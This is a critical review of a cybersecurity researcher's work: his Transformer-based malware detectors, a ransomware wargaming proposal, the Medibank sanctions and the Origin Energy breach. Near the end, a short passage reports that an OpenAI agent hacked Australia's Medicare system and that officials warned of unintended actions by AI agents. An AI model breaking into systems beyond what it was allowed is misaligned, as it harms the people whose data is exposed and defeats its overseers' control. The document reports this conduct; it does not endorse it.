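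The training set had 417 samples from 13 ransomware families and 277 harmless programs. The test set had 88 samples from four other families (LockBit, Maze, Petya and WannaCry) and 25 harmless programs. Keeping whole families out of the training data is a much stricter test than splitting the samples at random.

In the most convincing part of the work, they also deleted from the test programs every function that appeared in the training data, so the Transformer was tested only on functions it had never seen. Two LockBit samples had only three functions left after this, and the two best models still classified them correctly.

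The first experiment used standard vocabularies and split each instruction into several words, and its best models reached 93.58% accuracy. The second used joined words and custom vocabularies, and accuracy across six model versions ranged from 94.69% to 99.12%. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a small Transformer with 66 million adjustable parameters, shared the top score. Each caught all 88 ransomware samples and raised one false alarm. However, the team also changed the harmless programs in the test set between the experiments, so the new word format may not explain all of the improvement.

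The false alarm was a file named as part of Google's software updater. Five of the six models flagged it. Gaber and colleagues examined the file and suggested that it might be malicious after all, because it could check for debugging tools and used several other suspicious system calls. I would not put much weight on that, because Microsoft's own compiler adds most of the calls they listed to ordinary Windows programs. A detector has to avoid flagging legitimate updaters that look like malware.

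They compared Pulse with seven earlier detectors, with reported accuracies of 92.8% to 97.9%, and concluded that Pulse outperformed them. But the earlier results came from other datasets, one of which contained more than 62,000 files. Pulse was tested on 113 files, so each mistake lowered its accuracy by almost 0.9 percentage points. Two more mistakes would have put it at 97.3%, below the best earlier result. Showing that Pulse is better would require running the other detectors on the same files.

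### Alpha: more kinds of malware, in less time

A practical problem with Pulse was that Peekaboo took 10 to 15 minutes to record each program. In *Zero Day Malware Detection with Alpha*, Gaber, Ahmed and Janicke (2025) tried to shorten this time and cover six more types of malware: worms, which spread by themselves; trojans, which pose as legitimate software; spyware; botnet programs, which put a computer under an attacker's remote control; tools that attackers use after breaking in; and malware from advanced persistent threats (APTs), the long-running campaigns usually associated with states.

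Alpha has a separate DistilBERT model for each type. In the first experiment, the team used the full recordings and the same design as Pulse. In the second, they looked for a single minute that could replace the full recording. Accuracy on Maze was 79% with the first minute, 85% with the second and 100% with the third, and the team then used the third minute for everything else. Maze was one of the test families and had only nine samples, so it was a weak basis for the choice.

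The program has to run for about three minutes to reach the right "one minute of data", so a verdict takes longer than one minute. That could still be early enough, because none of the ransomware samples began encrypting within the first three minutes. However, Peekaboo's monitoring slows programs down, so encryption might start sooner on an ordinary computer.

When the models had only the third minute to work with, they made many more mistakes on some types. The team therefore added a first layer that uses the functions Pulse discarded. It counts how many of a program's functions match known malicious code and how many match known benign code. If the counts give a clear answer, Alpha stops there. Otherwise, it passes the remaining, unfamiliar functions to the Transformer.

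The table gives the number of false alarms in each experiment, on a test set of 25 harmless programs, and the final accuracy.

| Type | False alarms, full recording | False alarms, third minute | False alarms, with first layer added | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Worms | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| APTs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Tools | 1 | 2 | 1 | 98.7% |
| Spyware | 7 | 10 | 3 | 97.5% |
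| Botnets | 6 | 8 | 3 | 96.6% |
| Trojans | 9 | 14 | 3 | 96.3% |

The final version missed one trojan and one spyware sample. Gaber and colleagues pointed out that trojans and spyware do many of the same things as legitimate updaters and utilities, such as downloading files and changing system settings. They called for more of these legitimate programs in the training data.

The third column worries me. Without the first layer, the trojan model flagged 14 of 25 harmless programs, which is worse than chance. The first layer corrected most of the errors, but it did so by recognising familiar code. Across the seven types, it classified about three-quarters of the cases, including 68 of the 88 ransomware samples, before they reached the Transformer.

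Using familiar code undercuts the paper's central claim that Alpha detects "truly new" malware because it cannot rely on functions it has seen before. It is still sensible in a working product, since real malware authors routinely reuse code. The 100% result for ransomware mostly reflects this reuse. The first experiment is better evidence on unfamiliar code, with accuracy ranging from 90% for trojans to 99% for ransomware.

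According to the paper, the team also trained the final layer, a support vector machine, on the test samples and their correct labels, then reported how well it separated those same samples. A real detector has to set its dividing line before new files arrive. The line is simple, so the effect may be small, but the scores are closer to a best case than to a forecast of real performance. Pulse seems to have the same flaw, since changing the harmless programs in its test set shifted its dividing line.

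The training labels are also rough. The team labelled a function malicious if it came from malware and did not appear in any of the 277 harmless programs. For ransomware, this comparison removed only about 6% of the distinct functions. Many of the other 94% are probably harmless, routine code that those 277 programs happened not to contain, so the model may partly have learned which compilers and code libraries ransomware authors use. Such a model can work well, but it may miss ransomware built with different tools and flag harmless programs built with the same ones.

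To compare Alpha with other research, the team used the simple average of its seven scores, an accuracy of 98.43%. The nine results from other studies again came from different datasets, and at least two of them concerned Android apps rather than Windows programs. Gaber and colleagues acknowledged that such comparisons are difficult, but concluded that Alpha surpassed the earlier methods. In their preprint's abstract, they claimed "perfect accuracy" for ransomware, worms and APTs, but they changed this to "excellent accuracy" in the journal version of December 2025.

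They released their trained models and scripts, so other groups can check the results. A paper from another group, *Multimodal Multi-Agent Ransomware Analysis Using AutoGen* (2026), includes Pulse in its survey of Transformer-based ransomware detectors.

### What the scores mean outside the laboratory

In the Pulse test, 78% of the files were ransomware. Nearly all files on a real computer are harmless, so a good score on the test does not show that detection would be as accurate there.

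A hypothetical company has 1,000,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. A detector with 99% recall (the share of malicious files it catches) and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 99 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless files, or 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts, about 1%, would be correct.

Pulse flagged one of the 25 harmless files, a rate of 4%. At that rate, the same company would get about 40,000 false alarms, and only one alert in 400 would be right. But with only 25 files, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%.

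Alpha's perfect scores have the same weakness. A detector that wrongly flags 11% of harmless files would have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 25. For half of the company's alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%, and showing that with reasonable confidence would take roughly 30,000 harmless files with no false alarms. Peekaboo's collection has 1,973 harmless files, and testing on all those not used for training would have been an easy improvement.

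Alpha's use of seven separate models adds a further difficulty. In the tests, each model had to distinguish one type of malware from harmless software. A company would not know in advance which type an unknown file might be, so it would have to run the file through all seven models, any of which could raise a false alarm. Gaber and colleagues recognised this and planned to combine the models into one.

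Alpha is also too slow to scan every file. A million files at three minutes each would take one machine more than five years. Alpha makes more sense as a second opinion on files that a faster tool has marked as suspicious. If 100 of 1,000 such files were malicious, a detector that caught all 100 and had a 4% false-alarm rate would raise 36 false alarms, and about 74% of its alerts would be right. That would be useful if the suspicious but harmless files were no harder to judge than the 25 in the test, but they would probably be harder because they would include many updaters.

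Neither paper measures how well detection works as malware changes over time. The team divided the samples by family, not by date. The training data includes BlackCat, which appeared in 2021, while more than half of the ransomware test samples are WannaCry, which dates from 2017. The test therefore partly measures whether a model trained on newer ransomware can recognise older ransomware, but defenders need to detect ransomware that is newer than the training data.

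Alanazi and Alsiyat (2026) argue in *MalBERT-Temporal* that the random splits common in malware benchmarks let information from later malware into the training data, which hides how detectors get worse as malware changes. Holding out whole malware families avoids some problems with random splits, but not this one. Ahmed co-wrote a book chapter with Seraj in 2020 on the general problem, known as concept drift. A fair test would train Alpha on samples up to a certain date and test it on later ones.

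The detectors in these papers are also untested against attackers who know how they work. Gaber and colleagues argued that attempts to escape Peekaboo would themselves look suspicious, for example if a program sat idle for an unusually long time. This is plausible for crude tricks, but they did not test whether someone could fool the Transformer while behaving normally.

### Research grants

The largest grant on Ahmed's Adelaide University profile is A$885,000 from the Cyber Security Research Centre for a project called Augmenting Cyber Defence Capability, which ran from 2022 to 2024. In 2022 he also had A$10,000 in funding from the National Security College and the Defence Science and Technology Group for work on Australia's defence against Ransomware 2.0.

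His current ransomware project studies the people who use the software rather than the software itself. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, is providing A$318,926 through its industry doctoral programme for the study, "Dark Web Analytics for Ransomware Threat Actor Profiling", which runs from 2026 to 2030. The dark web is the part of the internet reachable only with special software that hides users' identities and locations. Ransomware groups use it to recruit partners, name victims and publish stolen data. Double extortion has thus given researchers evidence they did not have when gangs only locked files. This evidence is not neutral, because the gangs choose what to post and have good reason to exaggerate.

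## Public commentary and views on AI, 2021 to 2026

Ahmed also writes about cybercrime for the general public, mainly in The Conversation, a website where academics explain the news. Other publishers may reprint its articles for free. He has written for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, a foreign-policy organisation. Two sites for doctors, Healthed and newsGP, have author pages for him.

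His Adelaide University profile, which he last updated in February 2026, mentions regular appearances in newspapers and on radio and television, with a global audience of "more than a billion people", and a readership of over one million for his Conversation articles. The readership figure is easier to believe because The Conversation counts how often people open each article. The profile includes no explanation of the billion figure. Figures that large usually come from adding up the whole audience of every outlet that quoted someone, including people who never saw the quote.

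Edith Cowan University gave Ahmed media awards in 2021 for its most widely read Conversation article, in 2022 for his contribution to the media, and in 2023 for the best expert commentary.

In *Cybersecurity in the Indo-Pacific*, an early recorded talk for the institute's Western Australian branch, Ahmed discussed how easy it is to launch a cyberattack and how individuals can stay safe. The talk probably dates from 2021, since the institute's summary mentions ransoms paid "in 2021 alone" and Ahmed was still a lecturer, a post he left in 2022. The summary also describes hospitals as a "pressure point", an idea he later used in his writing on ransomware.

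Adelaide University lists a 2026 paper that Ahmed wrote with the legal scholar Brendan Walker-Munro for the journal *Minerva*, "'A Lie Cannot Live': How Research Misconduct Allegations Could Become Weaponised in Academia". Weaponising an allegation means deliberately using it to harm someone, whether or not it is true. The word "could" in the title suggests that the paper is more a warning about a possible danger than a count of cases.

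### The case for ransomware wargames

Ahmed makes his main policy proposal in *Building Ransomware Resilience in Australia*, an article he wrote for the institute with Sascha-Dominik Bachmann, a law professor at the University of Canberra. The two had already written together about Ransomware 2.0 and false information.

Bachmann and Ahmed were responding to the 2022 attack on the health insurer Medibank. On 23 January 2024, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity and electronic spying agency, announced sanctions on a Russian, Aleksandr Ermakov, over the release of 9.7 million records on the dark web (*Cyber sanction imposed on Russian cybercriminal for 2022 Medibank Private compromise*, 2024). The institute's copy of the article has no date, but Bachmann and Ahmed discuss the sanctions and treat Ermakov as still at large. News of his arrest came out on 21 February,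 so they probably wrote the article in the four weeks after the sanctions were announced.

They argue that to punish a foreign hacker, a country has to identify the person, negotiate with another government and get the suspect extradited. Australia has no extradition treaty with Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, which they call the big four sources of cyber threats. They conclude that sanctions on individual criminals "will hardly have any impact", and add that sanctions had made Ermakov "somewhat famous".

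Since Australia cannot rely on punishment, they want it to prepare better. They propose ransomware wargaming, exercises that rehearse the methods of known ransomware groups before an attack. They say ordinary cyber wargames mainly test whether attackers can get in and defenders can stop them. A ransomware wargame would also cover how particular gangs work.

Bachmann and Ahmed do not describe an exercise in detail, but a hospital could run one like this. The organisers pick a gang that usually steals a staff password, deletes the backups, copies patient records and then locks the computers on a weekend night. Staff have to decide who may disconnect the network at 2 a.m., how to treat patients without their records, and what to tell the public if the gang threatens to publish the records. If nobody on the night shift has the authority to disconnect the network, the hospital finds out before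 a real attack.

Wargames are a sensible way to prepare, but Bachmann and Ahmed also believe the exercises would help investigators identify foreign criminals faster. It is hard to see how, because although a rehearsal can teach staff to preserve evidence, investigators usually identify gang members through seized servers, traced payments, informants or the criminals' own mistakes.

They also argue that Australia's small population makes defences easier to mandate. This advantage is smaller when companies send work abroad, as the Origin Energy breach later showed.

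Finally, they want the public to learn about the exercises through television advertisements, government phone apps and children's internet safety guides. They warn that advances in AI and quantum computing may soon weaken the usual advice to use passphrases and multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The warning about AI is plausible, because a convincing fake message or call can persuade someone to hand over the code. The warning about quantum computing is weaker, because a large quantum computer could break some widely used encryption but would not help a criminal guess a six-digit code that expires in a few minutes.

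### What happened to the Medibank suspect

Information Age reported in *Medibank hacker detained in Russia* that experts had not expected the sanctions to lead to an arrest. But within about a month, Russian authorities had detained three men, apparently including Ermakov, whom they accused of running SugarLocker, a service that supplies ransomware to other criminals.

He received two years' probation, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *U.S. Offered $10M for Hacker Just Arrested by Russia* (2024). Bachmann and Ahmed had feared that he would escape prosecution, but a court convicted him without extradition. However, the case was about SugarLocker, not Medibank, and probation is a light sentence for someone accused of exposing the records of nearly ten million people. A security expert also speculated in The Record's *Russia arrests SugarLocker ransomware members* that a different hacker with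 the same name might have attacked Medibank.

There is also no good evidence that the sanctions caused the arrest. The Record reported that police had searched the group's apartments earlier in January, so the Russian investigation may have begun before Australia named anyone. Shefel, another defendant in the case, told KrebsOnSecurity that his own arrest was payback for reporting his former boss's son to the police. This is only his account, but it does not involve Australia.

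The Australian Signals Directorate (2024) took the opposite view, calling sanctions "a key tool in deterring cybercrime", but gave little proof. According to Gallagher's *Ransomware reporting mandates*, the directorate recorded 9% more extortion-related incidents in 2023–24 than in the year before. That increase does not show that sanctions failed, because the first one came more than halfway through that financial year.

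Sanctions can also work in ways that Bachmann and Ahmed did not consider. Sending money to a sanctioned person is a crime in Australia, which gives victims a reason not to pay. Exposure may also hurt the criminal. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) published the view that naming Ermakov had damaged him, regardless of any arrest. A hacker whose real name is public is a risky business partner and an easy target for other criminals. Bachmann and Ahmed were right that sanctions are a poor substitute for a trial, but their claim of "hardly any impact" was too strong for the evidence they had.

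### Exercises and a reporting law

Bachmann and Ahmed wrote that law enforcement agencies gave hardly any attention to ransomware wargaming, but this was already changing. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a ransomware exercise with Europol, the European Union's police agency, in 2024. It reused the material for a larger exercise in Singapore in 2025, alongside a summit of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, an international group of governments. According to the institute's *Counter Ransomware Initiative Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (2026), Canada paid for the Singapore exercise and Australia was among the governments that supported it.

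A local example is the interactive ransomware game described in the Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre's *Gamification Impact Case Study*. The centre made the game for Western Australian government executives with CSIRO and the state's digital government office, and Edith Cowan University supported the project. Such examples suggest that the proposal was practical, but they do not show that the 2024 article influenced anyone. Ahmed has continued related work, and in 2025 AIPS credited him with research on wargames about cyber espionage and on games that teach people about scams.

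Australia's main new law on ransomware took a different approach by requiring some businesses to report ransom payments. After considering a ban on payments, the government chose compulsory reporting in its November 2023 cybersecurity strategy, according to The Record's *Australia drops plans to ban ransomware payments in new national cyber strategy*. Since 30 May 2025, businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million have had 72 hours to report a ransom payment. An impact analysis by the Australian Government (2024) estimated that this threshold would cover only 6.56% of registered businesses, though these account for about half of all business turnover.

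The government planned mandatory ransomware reporting because it wanted better information. Only one in five ransomware victims come forward, according to an Australian Institute of Criminology figure quoted by Enterprise Security Tech. Bachmann and Ahmed did not discuss the plan, although the government had announced it about two months before they wrote. It would help their proposal, because the designers of a wargame need to know what the gangs are doing now. But the duty applies only to payments, so an organisation that refuses to pay does not have to report under it, even though it may have learned the most useful lessons.

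### The Origin Energy breach

Origin Energy, Australia's largest electricity and gas retailer, revealed a possible data breach on 22 July 2026. It first said it did not believe the intruder had obtained card or bank details. A day later it disclosed that the intruder might have seen the last four digits of customers' card numbers or the last three of their account numbers, according to SBS News' *Origin Energy reports customer bank, credit card details caught up* (2026).

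In *What to know about the Origin Energy hack*, an article for The Conversation, Ahmed (2026) explained how criminals could use data from such a hack with AI. The financial news site Switzer republished it on 27 July.

Ahmed first describes how criminals can use AI to sort through personal records. Before ChatGPT, he writes, a hacker with two million records would have needed a lot of time to plan a phishing campaign, in which scammers pose as a trusted sender to obtain money, passwords or access. Now AI can scan the records instantly and pick out, for example, people in wealthy suburbs by their postcodes. Criminals can then combine names, addresses and phone numbers with AI searches of social media to choose the most promising victims.

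In Ahmed's example, criminals then send a customer a message saying that the credit card ending in 1234 has been suspended and asking them to click on a link. The real digits make the message look genuine. Finally, criminals can use the stolen details to forge documents, such as electricity bills that demand payment or papers good enough to fool a bank.

The first step is the least convincing, because any database program can sort two million records by postcode in seconds, and could long before ChatGPT. The sample message does not need AI either, since ordinary mail-merge software can put each customer's last four digits into the same text.

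AI matters more when every message has to be different. If a person needed five minutes to look up each victim and write a suitable message, 900,000 messages would take 75,000 hours, or more than 37 years of full-time work. A language model could cut that to a small fraction. This part of Ahmed's argument is plausible, and he knew the subject, having co-written a 2022 paper on RAIDER, a system for detecting spear phishing (phishing tailored to a particular person). But for AI-assisted targeting he links to a blog post by Paubox, which sells email security and so has a commercial interest in the threat. The post is not evidence that anyone had used AI to target Origin's customers this way.

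Ahmed has much better evidence for forgery. Commonwealth Bank and National Australia Bank had both reported large numbers of fraudulent home loan applications containing fake payslips and other documents made with AI. He also cites industry estimates of more than A$4 billion in fraudulent mortgages across the four major banks. That figure is the total value of the suspect loans, not the banks' losses or the share that involved AI. Using a fake payslip to exaggerate one's own income is also a different crime from using stolen data to impersonate a customer. The banks' reports show that AI forgeries can get past professional checks, but not that criminals were making them from breached records.

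### What the investigation found

Origin finished most of its review in August. The table compares the later figures in Information Age's *Origin Energy reveals full bank account numbers exposed* (2026) with what was public when Ahmed wrote.

| | Late July 2026 | 24 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Hacker claimed 2 million; Origin gave no figure | About 900,000 |
| Bank accounts | Last three digits | Full numbers for about 60 people |
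| Identity documents | None disclosed | About 100 document numbers, no scanned copies |
| Government concessions | None disclosed | Numbers for about 15,000 people |

Ahmed had presented the two million figure as the hacker's claim, and it turned out to be more than double the real number. The full bank account numbers made the headline, but they were exposed for only about one customer in 15,000. The 15,000 concession numbers may be more useful for the kind of scam he described, because a criminal could pose as the agency that pays a pension. The breach also exposed personal circumstances that some customers had shared with Origin, and knowing that someone is struggling to pay a bill helps a scammer more than knowing three digits of their account number.

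The theft may not have required AI. Investigators reportedly suspected a former employee of Accenture, a consulting firm that helped run Origin's call centres in Manila, though nobody had proved this by late August. Ahmed never claimed that the hacker used AI to get in.

By then, nobody was known to have published the data, according to *Information Age*. The alleged hacker said he had reached an agreement with Origin. Ahmed still told customers to stay on guard. No deal can guarantee that a thief has deleted every copy, as the security researcher Troy Hunt explained in *Weekly Update 514*. If Origin paid, the Cyber Security Act 2024 would require it to tell the government but not its customers.

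Most of Ahmed's advice is standard and sound. He tells readers to contact the company through its official website, use a different password for every account and check their bank transactions. Another academic, Graeme Hughes of Griffith University, told SBS that the breach was unlikely to cause payment fraud. Both views can be right, because a scammer who has only the last four digits of a card can't charge it but can use them to trick the owner into revealing the rest.

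Ahmed advises customers to consider removing their bank details from utility accounts for now and paying each bill by hand. This may limit the damage from another breach, although it cannot recover data that someone has already copied. It could also leave customers more exposed to fake bills, one of the scams he warns about in the same article. A customer who pays by direct debit can ignore a fake electricity bill, but one who pays by hand has to decide whether each bill is real.

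He also calls multi-factor authentication "critical" for financial accounts. He and Bachmann expressed doubts about it in 2024, but the two views are compatible, because a measure that fails against a determined ransomware gang can still stop a scammer who has bought a list of names. Ahmed co-wrote a 2023 review of multi-factor authentication in connected healthcare, which had 154 Scopus citations on the Adelaide list in late 2026, slightly more than his review of AI malware detection.

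### AI as a criminal's tool, and AI acting alone

In the Origin article, a person chooses to commit the crime and AI handles the routine work. This view was already common. The Australian Signals Directorate had warned in its 2024 report that AI lets criminals operate with less skill.

By late 2026 the official warnings went further. In its annual report, which The Straits Times covered on 27 October in *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat* (2026), the directorate called AI "the defining force in the cyber threat landscape" of the past year. It had issued more than 4,400 warnings about possible malicious activity, 80% more than the year before. Ahmed's article had concerned criminals, and most of what the directorate wrote about AI concerned criminals and foreign governments. But it added that new threats had emerged in recent weeks from "the unintended actions of AI agents and model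 testing". AI agents are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision.

Australia had its own case. An article from The Conversation, which VicNews published as *Could an 'Australian AI' protect us from being hacked?* (2026), begins with the news that an OpenAI agent had hacked the country's Medicare system earlier that year. (VicNews credits the article only to "Contributed", and there is no sign that Ahmed wrote it. His July article does list Medicare among the companies that hackers had breached, but he probably meant Medibank.)

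Ahmed's article was advice for households and came before the directorate's warning and the Medicare news, so it would be unfair to criticise him for omitting them. But both matter for his wargaming proposal, because an exercise based on the habits of known gangs may not prepare an organisation for an AI agent that breaks in without anyone intending it to.

Ahmed is not known to have commented publicly on AI that acts without human direction, or on whether governments should regulate AI. The closest he comes to discussing AI regulation in the Origin article is a mention of Australia's scam prevention law, which imposes duties on banks, telecommunications companies and social media platforms, not on the companies that build AI. Parliament passed the law in February 2025, but its obligations were still not in force in July 2026.
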